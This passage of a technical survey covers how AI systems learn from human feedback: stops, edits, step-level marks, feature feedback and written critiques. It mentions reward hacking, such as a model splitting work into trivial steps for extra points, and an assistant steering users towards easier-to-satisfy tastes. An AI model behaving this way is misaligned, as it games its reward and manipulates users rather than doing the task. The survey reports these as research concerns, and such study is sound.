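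Ghosal and colleagues use a different option set, in which the rater sees the whole planned trajectory and picks the best moment to end it. A stop after step 10 then also implies that stopping at step 5 would have been worse. That conclusion is wrong if the rater was merely slow to reach the button. The two-option model of Jeon and colleagues avoids this inference.

Baur and colleagues tested what happens when a system misjudges the rater's strictness. Their simulated rater was far more lenient than the system assumed, so the system mistook tolerant silence for approval. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly the best possible, the scores of robots that learned from stops alone fell from 84.1 to 29.0 in one grid task and from 90.0 to 20.0 in another.

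When a person can give several types of feedback, the types they don't use can also be informative. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction sent the robot through lava, so switching it off was the sensible choice. A system that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the stop. But this inference backfired when the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random, and the researchers advise against using it for people who choose between types poorly.

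### Edits as corrections

People who use AI to write often fix its drafts, which gives developers corrections without paying a rater. As with other corrections, developers can have the model imitate the edited text or train it to prefer that text to the original. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) also describes a third method, which is to train the model to minimize the amount of editing. A draft that the user leaves alone counts as an "empty edit", for which that amount is zero.

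The first two methods assume different option sets in the choice model. Imitation assumes that the edit is the best of all the texts the user could have written, while preference training assumes only that it is better than the draft.

*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) compared these two readings on real edits from Amazon's translation service. The main dataset had about 24,000 English–Hindi segments, each with an older system's translation and a human editor's revision. The researchers had selected revisions that made the style more conversational or tidied the punctuation. They trained a newer, stronger model on this data, then measured how many of 5,000 test segments passed seven quality checks by an AI judge.

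Imitating the edits raised the pass rate by 1.8 percentage points. Preference training changed it by −0.4 points, which is within the noise. The editors had repaired the old translations rather than translating from scratch, so 55% of their versions were closer to the old system's output and only 24% were closer to the new model's. An edited version was therefore the best text an editor could easily make from a weak draft, and it was often worse overall than what the new model already wrote. Standard preference training can still make such a text more likely, because it controls only the difference in likelihood between the two versions.

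The researchers' own method makes both versions less likely, but reduces the old translation's probability more. It also penalises the model if its original answer becomes less likely, and limits how far its word-by-word predictions can drift. The pass rate rose by 14.9 points, and professional translators who checked 2,000 segments found a rise of 13.8 points. The gains were in style and fluency, while the share of segments that passed the AI judge's accuracy check fell by 5.4 points. On English–Turkish data, the overall gain was 4.6 points, but no human checked this result. Amazon doesn't disclose the absolute pass rates, so it's hard to say how good the translations became.

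Edits can be more useful as comparisons when skilled people revise the kind of text the developer wants to judge. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,282 AI-written paragraphs edited by experts, treating each edited version as better than the original. These models agreed with human judgments of writing quality up to 74% of the time, on a benchmark where leading language models barely beat chance. In a separate test, experienced writers agreed with the best model's choices 66% of the time. Developers can also combine imitation and comparison. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, an earlier translation study, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) got their best results by training models to imitate the edits first and then training on the edits as preferences.

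Ordinary users often don't edit so thoroughly. For *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) collected 53,600 edits that 1,141 software developers made to AI-written code. The developers mostly either kept a piece of code whole or deleted it. Deletion resembles a stop signal, since it shows that the developer preferred no code to this code, but not what they wanted instead. Developers abandoned 31% of the pieces within 15 minutes of accepting them, so a system that treated acceptance as approval would have learned the wrong lesson from those pieces.

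Liang and colleagues also trained small language models to predict the final code from the AI's draft and the developer's first edit. Training brought the predictions closer to what developers eventually wrote, but it also made the models rely too much on the first edit. In 26% of their errors, they predicted no further changes. On 15 test problems, the best trained model scored 0.53 out of 1, compared with 0.71 for the best large model without this training.

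### When the rater is careless

How carefully people choose depends partly on the channel. Picking the better of two clips is usually easier than steering a robot, which suggests a higher β for comparisons than for demonstrations. Developers have often used a single β for every channel, but Ghosal and colleagues estimate it separately for each one. They tell a person which reward function to pursue, collect some feedback, and find the β that makes this feedback most probable.

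The study tested this with seven people on a grid task in which the controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. The estimated β gave better results than the default of 1 for demonstrations, but it made little difference for comparisons because the participants answered those almost perfectly. Seven people are too few to establish typical values, but the study shows that one person's β can differ between kinds of feedback. It didn't include corrections.

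The rug example shows how much a wrong β can matter for a correction. After the three messages, the robot is 96% sure that the rug is delicate, so it plans the detour. The rater, in a hurry, nudges it onto the direct route by mistake, a slip that a rater with β = 0.2 would make 40% of the time. If the robot reads the nudge with β = 1, it remains 95% sure that the rug is delicate. If it reads the nudge as a careful correction with β = 5, the slip outweighs the three correct messages and the robot becomes 97% sure that the rug is harmless. The nudge multiplies the odds in favour of a harmless rug by e^(2β), which is about 7 in the first case and 22,000 in the second.

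Setting β too low does less damage than setting it too high. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the rater always picks the best option, the true reward function is among those that fit best, whatever β the system assumes. A β that is too low only makes the system less confident than it could be. But when the rater picks a worse option, the probability of that choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise developers who are unsure of β to choose a low value.

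Baur and colleagues, again using simulated raters, measured how much assuming the wrong β hurts learning from demonstrations. The rater had a β of 0.1, but the system assumed a β of 10. The system's score fell from 80.4 to 15.0 in one grid task and from 95.0 to 9.9 in another. In a third task, where demonstrations had worked poorly anyway, it fell only from 46.5 to 43.0.

For corrections, the closest test comes from Misra and colleagues, who had a language model play the user. This simulated user had hidden preferences, such as a brief text in the second person. A careful version of the user edited each draft to satisfy all of them, while a hasty version applied only a random subset each time. Both would have been content with the same ideal text. The researchers trained a writing model on one user's edits and then counted how much editing the careful user still had to do on 200 new tasks,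 relative to the length of the draft:

| Training method | Summaries, careful edits | Summaries, hasty edits | Emails, careful edits | Emails, hasty edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferring the edits | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

For summaries, imitating careful edits removed over 40% of the remaining work, while imitating hasty ones removed almost none. The model had learned to reproduce the faults the hasty user left. More data may not help, because the error bound that Misra and colleagues prove for imitation includes a term that doesn't shrink with the number of edits. That term is smaller when users are more likely to fix everything at once.

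Preference training doesn't require edits to be complete, and it did better than imitation on hasty edits in both tasks. But it isn't a safe default, because with careful edits to summaries it left the user with more work than no training did.

Adjusting β also has limits, because β describes random mistakes and people make systematic ones. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, an estimated β helped the system learn from short-sighted demonstrators, who gave too little weight to later rewards, but not from those who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. When this overestimation was most extreme, the demonstrations fitted every candidate reward function about equally badly.

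## Marks on single steps, passages and features

Raters who can't correct an output can often still point to what is wrong with it. They can mark a step in a solution, a passage in a text, or a feature (a property that separates two cases).

### The credit-assignment problem

A system that receives one verdict on a long piece of work has to find out which parts led to it, which is called the credit-assignment problem. Suppose an assistant works through a mathematics problem in ten steps, makes a mistake in step 7, and has its final answer marked wrong. The simplest form of training then makes all ten steps less likely in future, including the six good ones before the mistake.

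Suppose the learner starts out thinking that each step has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and that any wrong step spoils the answer. The chance of at least one wrong step is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. After the verdict "wrong", the chance that any particular step is wrong rises to 0.10/0.65, or 15%. A rater who instead checks the steps in order and stops at the first error settles seven of them:

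| | Before feedback | After "wrong" on the result | After marks up to the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 6 | 10% | 15% | 0% |
| Step 7 | 10% | 15% | 100% |
| Steps 8 to 10 | 10% | 15% | 10% |

On harder problems, a verdict on the whole solution is even less informative about its steps. If each step of a ten-step solution has a 30% chance of being wrong, 97% of solutions fail, and learning that a solution failed raises the chance that any given step is wrong only from 30% to 31%. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts graded every step of AI solutions to olympiad problems. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right.

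A learner can still solve the credit-assignment problem by comparing many attempts. In the 10% example, solutions with a correct step 7 succeed 39% of the time (0.9⁹), and solutions with a wrong one never do. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that if the data cover the relevant situations well enough, learning from results needs no more data than learning from feedback on each step, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. If that factor were the square of the number of steps, a ten-step problem could need 100 times as much data.

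### The first experiments with step marks

Outcome supervision is feedback on the final result, and process supervision is feedback on the reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two at DeepMind on grade-school word problems. One version of their language model practised on problems and learned only from the attempts that reached the right answer. Another imitated full solutions that people had written. The two versions gave wrong final answers about equally often, 23.5% of the time for the first and 22.3% for the second.

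The models' reasoning differed more. When the final answer was right, raters found a faulty step in 19.8% of solutions from the model that learned from results and 11.4% of solutions from the model that imitated people. In one example, the model correctly multiplied six face masks a day by two, but explained that "there are 2 days in a day". The percentages are rough, because raters often disagreed about what counted as a fault.

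This comparison didn't test marks, because imitating a solution is learning from a demonstration. To test marks, Uesato and colleagues asked raters to find the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. They trained a reward model on the labels and used it to choose among 96 attempts at each problem. The chosen answers were wrong 14.1% of the time, compared with 14.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. Faulty reasoning behind right answers fell to 3.5% with the model trained on step labels and 4.4% with the one trained on final answers.

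The reward model trained only on final-answer labels did almost as well because it had still largely learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the raters' step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn that the result may not carry over to other fields, since bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer in mathematics.

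A much larger OpenAI experiment, reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), found a clear advantage for step marks. The researchers collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems, a dataset called PRM800K. Raters marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. The researchers used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, which falls to 0.17 if one of the steps drops to 0.2.

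When this model chose among 1,860 attempts at each problem, 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. On newer exam questions, with 100 attempts each, 72.9% of its choices were right, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test. They used the large process reward model in place of the raters to label the same solutions both step by step and as a whole, then trained smaller models on each set of labels. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. The result still depends on an AI model's labels, and the researchers used the marks only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the system that wrote them.

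The two studies used very different amounts of feedback, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether step marks improve final answers. Uesato and colleagues had about 10,000 step labels, while their reward model for final answers learned from 96 attempts at each training problem. Lightman and colleagues also found that a small number of step marks worked about as well as a large number of final-answer marks, and that step marks did better when both were plentiful. Their problems were also harder, and marking an answer wrong gives less information when most attempts fail.

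### Marks on passages

Raters can mark passages in essays and explanations, which don't divide into steps as neatly as calculations do. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked raters to mark three types of error in answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unverifiable sentences, and information missing from the answer as a whole. They trained a separate reward model for each type and added up the weighted scores.

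In one of their examples, the system writes that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, which is false, and then that it boils at a lower temperature there, which is true. Both sentences earn 0.3 for relevance. The false one loses 0.5 and the true one gains 0.5, so their rewards are −0.2 and 0.8. A reward model trained on comparisons would give the whole answer a single number, and the system would have to infer which sentence had lowered it.

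Raters spent about six minutes on each question whether they marked errors in one answer or compared four answers. When they then judged the two trained systems, they preferred the one trained on marks in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on comparisons in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. The lead is modest, but the system trained on comparisons had learned from the same kind of overall preference that the test used.

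Marks on separate error types don't show how much each type matters. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4, answers became about a quarter shorter, and the share of sentences that their reward model classified as factual fell from 82% to 76%. When they removed the relevance reward, the system copied long stretches of its source material. An overall comparison reflects how the rater weighs a false sentence against a missing one but doesn't show where either fault is, so each kind of feedback contains information that the other lacks.

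Developers can also turn marks into comparisons. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had raters highlight passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons. The language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each version to the one before. Raters highlighted about five disliked passages per answer, so one answer yielded about five comparisons, each between two versions that differed in only one passage.

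Marking up two answers and choosing between them took 455 seconds on average, only 9% longer than choosing alone. In human judgments, the model trained on the rewrites scored 1634 on the Elo scale, used to rate chess players, and the model trained on the raters' choices scored 1465. That gap implies that people would prefer the first model's answer about 73% of the time. Most of the gain came from comparing the full rewrite with the original, since a model trained on just those two versions scored 1612. The study used a small model and only 277 marked answers, so it doesn't establish how much a leading model would gain.

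### Step marks when computers check the results

Developers now train many reasoning models on results that a computer can check, such as a number with a known answer or a program with tests. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs no rater. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its R1 model and abandoned its early attempts at step-level rewards. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the company's reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and their correctness is hard to judge. A learned reward model can also lead to reward hacking, in which a system finds outputs that score well without being good.

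A system that earns a point for every acceptable step can hack the reward by splitting its work into 20 trivial steps, collecting 20 points instead of 10. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step-level feedback can produce needlessly long reasoning unless something limits the reasoning as a whole. Multiplying step probabilities instead favors fewer steps, since 20 steps at 0.98 each score only 0.67.

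Checking only the result lets bad reasoning through. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), training on results alone made four open models more accurate but substantially worsened their reasoning. Rewarding sound reasoning can improve the answers too. *PRIME* (2026) gave a reward only if another AI model also judged that the reasoning was consistent with the answer. Average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 43.2% to 47.1% for one with 14 billion.

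Neither remedy uses human marks, and most large sets of step labels no longer do either. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an automatic method that has a model finish the solution many times from each step and counts how often it reaches the known answer. If 8 of 10 continuations succeed after step 6 but only 1 of 10 after step 7, step 7 is probably wrong. But these labels depend on the model that writes the continuations. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that if the model corrects an earlier mistake, the faulty step looks better than it is.

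The method also needs a known final answer, which a proof doesn't have. *LeanPRM* (2026) avoids this problem by using Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. This produced 152,000 step labels without human raters. A small model trained on them labelled 74.7% of steps correctly in a test set of proofs from the same project, compared with 60.3% after training on the human labels in PRM800K. The test set favours the new labels, but the model also did better on three of four outside benchmarks.

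People still mark steps when they need a standard for judging automatic checkers. For *Hard2Verify*, experts spent over 500 hours on 200 solutions and labeled 1,860 steps. One process reward model scored 78.3 at finding the first error on an older benchmark but only 37.3 on these solutions. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker checkers accepted nearly every step.

Other recent benchmarks use human graders in the same way. For *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), graders read whole proofs and record the problems up to the first fatal error. For *OSReward* (2026), they replay the actions of a computer-operating AI agent one by one, then give a verdict with written reasons. That project took about 800 hours.

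### Naming a feature that separates two cases

Marks on steps and passages apply to one output. A rater can convey something more general by naming a feature that separates two cases. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, set out a protocol for this, with animals as the example:

1. The system sees a new animal, such as a seahorse.
2. It predicts a class and names a similar animal that it has seen before: "mammal, like a horse".
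3. If the class is right, the rater does nothing.
4. If it is wrong, the rater gives the right class and a feature that separates the two animals: "fish, because it lives in water".

The theory assumes that the animals fall into m groups, that all members of a group belong to the same class, and that any two groups from different classes can be separated by a single feature. The system isn't given the groups. Living in water, for example, only has to separate the seahorse's group from the horse's group. It doesn't separate all fish from all mammals, since whales live in water too.

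Under these assumptions, a simple algorithm makes at most m² mistakes, however many features exist. It keeps a list of rules, each with one or more conditions. After the mistake about the seahorse, it adds "doesn't live in water" to the rule it had based on the horse. If no rule fits a new animal and the system's default guess is wrong, the algorithm creates a rule for that animal, and the rule's first condition is the feature the rater named.

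Every mistake therefore adds exactly one condition to the list. Each group has at most one rule, because a rule based on one member fits all the others. If there are m groups, each rule has at most m conditions, because it starts with one and each later condition permanently excludes another group. There are at most m rules, so there can be at most m² mistakes. For 10 groups the limit is 100, however many features there are.

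Dasgupta and colleagues tested the algorithm on 101 animals in seven classes, with a computer naming separating features at random. In the run they describe, the algorithm made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly. Seven classes need at least seven groups, so the guarantee would have allowed at least 49 mistakes.

In theory, the advantage of feature feedback over labels can be unlimited. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) constructs a problem in which there is no limit on the mistakes of a system that receives only labels, while a system that receives features makes at most one, because one answer from the rater is enough to prevent any more.

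These guarantees assume that the rater always names a suitable feature. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, allow for k exceptions, such as a platypus, that don't fit the groups. At most s of the exceptions may lead the rater to name the same misleading feature for the same rule. Their algorithm adds a condition only after the rater has named the feature more than s times, and it makes at most

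(m + k)((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)

mistakes. With 10 groups, the limit is 110 if there are no exceptions and 510 if there are five, two of which can mislead in the same way.

Feature feedback can also have weaker guarantees than labels when the rater makes mistakes, even if it is far better than labels when the rater is perfect. If a system can learn from a perfect rater's labels with a limited number of mistakes, then some method can also learn from the labels of a rater who errs, with a mistake rate that approaches that of the best available rule. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that this doesn't hold in general for feature feedback.

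### Where marks mislead

A solution can be wrong even though each step looks right. Suppose the question asks for the median exam mark and the assistant calculates the mean in ten correct steps. A rater who checks only whether each step follows from the last will pass all ten, but checking the final answer would catch the mistake.

Raters can penalise a bad plan if their instructions allow it and they can see where the plan leads. Uesato and colleagues counted a step as a major mistake if the system would have to undo it to reach the solution. The labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025) accept a step in the wrong direction if the approach is logical. Early in the PRM800K project, raters guided solutions by approving one step at a time, and the solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made little progress.

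Marks can also count against good steps that the rater can't easily check. Under the PRM800K instructions, raters were to mark a step negative if it contained a calculation they couldn't easily verify, even if the calculation was correct. *VersaPRM* has a similar rule for steps that take extensive effort to verify. Such rules keep unsupported claims out, but they also train a reward model to score familiar methods higher. Automatic checkers have the same difficulty. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an AI checker failed to verify three valid proofs because it lacked background on the field's conventions, and it accepted some false proofs because they looked rigorous.

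Uesato and colleagues see some benefit in keeping a system to steps that people understand. An assistant rewarded for how satisfied its users are later could gain by steering them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If raters judge each action by itself, a later change in users' tastes doesn't raise the reward for that action. This argument is theoretical, and their experiments on word problems couldn't test it.

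The restriction is a disadvantage when the system could find methods that people don't know. A developer can train a system to design computer chips by measuring each chip's area and power consumption. But to mark the design steps, the developer needs raters who know how to lay out a chip, and they may reject a good layout because no engineer would have drawn it.

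## Critiques: how comments in words become a training signal

Training adjusts a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how likely it is to write each word, but a critique such as "Divide by the exams sat" doesn't specify how to adjust them. Researchers have used critiques in training in several ways. A model can revise its output using the comment and learn from the revision. A reward model can learn to write its own critiques. Training can also use how much a comment changes the probability of each word.

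### Imitating the revision

Imitation learning from language feedback turns each critique into an example to imitate. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with 5,000 comments from paid annotators. The procedure has five steps:

1. A version of GPT-3 summarises a post.
2. An annotator describes the summary's most important shortcoming in their own words.
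3. The model writes five revisions, with the post, the summary and the comment in its input.
4. The model estimates how likely it is that each revision takes the comment into account, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one.
5. The researchers train a model to write this revision when it is given only the post.

The last step maximises log π(x* | c), where π(x* | c) is the probability the model gives the chosen revision x* for the post c. The comment doesn't appear in this expression, so it affects the weights only through the revision, which is a correction that a model writes on the annotator's behalf.

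Human evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the model that had written the first drafts. Training on the annotators' own summaries gave 28.9%, although those summaries were better than the revisions. The revisions were probably easier to learn from because they were closer to what the model already tended to write.

Comparisons from the same annotators were more useful than the comments. A reward model trained on the comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries for each post, and the summaries it picked beat those from every model trained on examples. In a separate evaluation, it chose among 64 summaries from the critique-trained model, and evaluators preferred its choices to human summaries 50.8% of the time.

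The comments also explain only part of the improvement in the revisions. Evaluators preferred the revision to the first draft 59.4% of the time when the model revised without a comment, and 63.9% of the time when it had one. Picking the best of five revisions raised the figure to 69.1%.

In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023), Chen, Scheurer and colleagues applied the method to short Python programs. One program was supposed to add the three lowest positive numbers in a list but added the three lowest numbers of any kind. The annotator pointed this out and wrote, "It needs to disregard negatives and 0." The repaired program removes those numbers before sorting the list. The researchers used automatic tests, rather than a model, to decide which repairs were good enough to learn from.

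Their model had 6.1 billion parameters and at first could barely use the comments, so they trained a separate copy on 44 human-written repairs. This copy then used human comments on failed programs to solve 78 of 128 further tasks at least once in 30 attempts. Training the original model on the copy's 78 repairs raised its success rate on new tasks from 26% to 36%, while training it on human repairs of the same tasks raised it to 33%. When OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote both the comments and the repairs, the best result was 25%, slightly below the original 26%. InstructGPT wrote that nothing needed fixing in 14% of a sample of its comments on these failing programs.

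### Reward models that write critiques

Imitating revisions requires a new comment for every output. A reward model can instead learn from a limited number of critiques and then score outputs that nobody has commented on.

In the design that *MM-RLHF* (2025) describes, one part of the reward model writes a critique and another part reads it before giving a score. The developer minimises the sum of two losses,

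ℓ_total = ℓ_critique + ℓ_score,

where the first term is small if the model would have written something like the human annotation and the second is small if it gives the right score. For the exam program, the first part would learn to write that line 14 counts missed exams, and the second that a program with this fault deserves a low score. Not every reward model of this kind learns from critiques. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes a simpler kind, which asks a language model whether an answer is correct and takes the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

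The quality of critiques matters for reward models that learn from them. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added AI-written critiques to the training data of a small reward model. The model scored 0.55 on reasoning questions without critiques, 0.75 with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, and 0.43 with critiques from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

Developers often train critique-writing reward models by showing them two answers and rewarding them for choosing the one that people preferred. A model that guesses will be right half the time, so this training also rewards bad critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people explain their preferences. When the models chose the right answer, their critiques were flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5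 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one example, a model correctly prefers one account of the French Revolution but praises its structure, while the human critic's reason is that the other account contains historical errors.

Wang and colleagues therefore compare the model's critique with the human one. An AI model extracts the main points of both and measures how far they overlap. The reward is then

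- −1 if the output has the wrong format,
- 0 if the model chooses the wrong answer,
- 1 if it chooses the right answer but the critiques overlap too little,
- 1 + λ if it chooses the right answer and the critiques overlap enough.

A second model learns to predict this reward for examples that have no human critique. The extra reward improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. It also led the model to use words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, while a model trained only on its choices more often wrote "clear" and "comprehensive".

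This method still reduces each human critique to a yes-or-no reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of the detail. They train a model to list the points that a good critique of two particular answers should make, using lists that an AI model derived from 12,000 human critiques. Another model checks the reward model's critique against the list. If m points match, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique scores

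2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that gets three points right, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. When all the reward model's attempts choose the wrong answer, the list is also used to show the model which points it missed or misstated. The model then tries again without being told which answer people preferred.

On a model with 12 billion parameters, this method reached an average accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 67.4% for training on choices alone and 67.2% for the method of Wang and colleagues. In this test, then, reducing a critique to a single judgement of overlap added nothing to training on choices alone. But the better method still relied heavily on a numerical score. Removing the score for critiques lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, while removing the guided second attempts lowered it by 1.0.

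### Comparing probabilities with and without the comment

A language model often gives a better answer when it has a comment in its input. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, uses this ability to train the model to do without the comment. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In SDPO, both are the same model, but only the teacher has the feedback in its input. The algorithm repeats four steps:

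1. The student writes an answer y to a question x.
2. The answer receives feedback f.
3. At each position in y, the algorithm calculates the probabilities of the possible next words twice, once with the feedback in the input and once without it.
4. It adjusts the weights to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The loss is

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_θ(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) ),

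where y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero if they are equal. The algorithm treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, since otherwise it could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

Hübotter and colleagues give the example of a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)` and receives the comment "Don't include n." A Python range stops just before its end value, so `range(1, n)` would leave n out. The important choice comes after the letter n, where the model can write a plus sign or close the bracket. Suppose the probabilities there are as follows:

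| Next symbol | Without the comment | With the comment | Log ratio | After one training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus sign | 90% | 10% | −2.20 | 82% |
| Closing bracket | 8% | 85% | +2.36 | 15% |
| Anything else | 2% | 5% | +0.92 | 3% |

The log ratio is the natural logarithm of a symbol's probability with the comment divided by its probability without it. Symbols with a positive log ratio tend to become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely. The last column assumes a step of size 1 on the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. At the start of the function, where the model writes `def` with or without the comment, the log ratio is about zero and little changes.

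For comparison, the researchers used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that trains a model using rewards alone. It samples several answers to a question and gives every word in an answer the same "advantage", which is the answer's reward minus the group's average. If one answer in four is right, the average is 0.25, and every word in a wrong answer gets −0.25, including `def`. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

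In this example, the model may also learn too broad a rule. Most people who ask for the numbers from 1 to n want n included. The loss does not distinguish a comment about one request from a rule for all requests, and the comment is no longer in the input after training, so a model that has learned from it may leave n out for everyone.

In the main experiment, all the feedback came from a program rather than a person. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 131 competition programming problems. The program ran the model's code and returned error messages or failed tests. If another of the model's attempts had solved the problem, the teacher also received that solution. SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

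The error messages account for only part of this. In shorter runs, SDPO reached 39.9% with the program's feedback alone, 42.6% with the model's own solutions alone and 48.3% with both. The teacher also has to stay stable, because it shares the student's weights. When it could change freely, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Limiting how fast it could change gave 50.6%.

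### Learning from a second attempt

SDPO uses the feedback to reassess the original answer. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model make a first attempt y₀ at a question x₀, receive a critique c₀ and make a second attempt y₁. Developers could reward both attempts, but the model may then get better at using critiques without getting better at first attempts, and users usually want a good answer the first time.

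Song and colleagues propose two remedies. The first trains the model to give its second answer straight away. It changes the weights in the direction

A(y₁) · ∇ log π_θ(y₁ | x₀), with A(y₁) = R(x₀, y₁) − b,

where ∇ log π_θ(y₁ | x₀) is the direction that makes y₁ more likely without the critique, R is the reward and b is the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, so b is 0.25, and all eight second attempts are right. Each second attempt then has an advantage of 0.75. If b were the average of the second attempts, as in ordinary GRPO, it would be 1 and every advantage would be zero, even though the critiques had worked perfectly. A wrong second attempt gets −0.25, which gives some protection against critiques that lead the model astray.

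The other remedy trains the model to predict the critique. The developer maximises

J(θ) − λ · E[ Σₕ −log π_θ(cₕ | xₕ, yₕ) ],

where J is the expected total reward over the attempts, cₕ is the critique of attempt yₕ and λ sets the weight of the prediction task. The words of the critique are themselves the training data here. A failed attempt that earns no reward still has a critique to learn from, and a model that can predict critiques can also criticise its own work later.

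A model with 235 billion parameters, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques in place of people. The learner was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The results below are for first attempts without a critique:

| Task | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Learning the second answer | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
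| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, scored out of 10) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Adding only a critique and a second attempt to GRPO helped a lot on one puzzle but barely helped on the other tasks. The new methods did better on every task, but their lead was much smaller in mathematics, where the training problems came from a different collection than the test problems. The critic was also about 30 times the size of the learner, so some of the gain may come from a small model learning from a much larger one.

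### Combining revisions with numerical rewards

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Critique-GRPO, which trains a model on its first attempts and revisions in the same update. The model writes n answers to each question, and each receives a reward and a critique. If any answer is right, training proceeds as in GRPO. If all are wrong, the model uses the critiques to revise them, and the algorithm adds k of the revisions to the group, preferring correct ones.

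Each answer's advantage A is its reward minus the average for the whole group, revisions included. With seven failed attempts and one successful revision, the average is 1/8. The revision gets +0.875 and the failed attempts get −0.125 each, where GRPO would have learned nothing. Apart from a limit on the size of each update, the algorithm maximises

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ rᵢₜ Aᵢ + (1/k) Σⱼ Σₜ ρⱼₜ Aⱼ.

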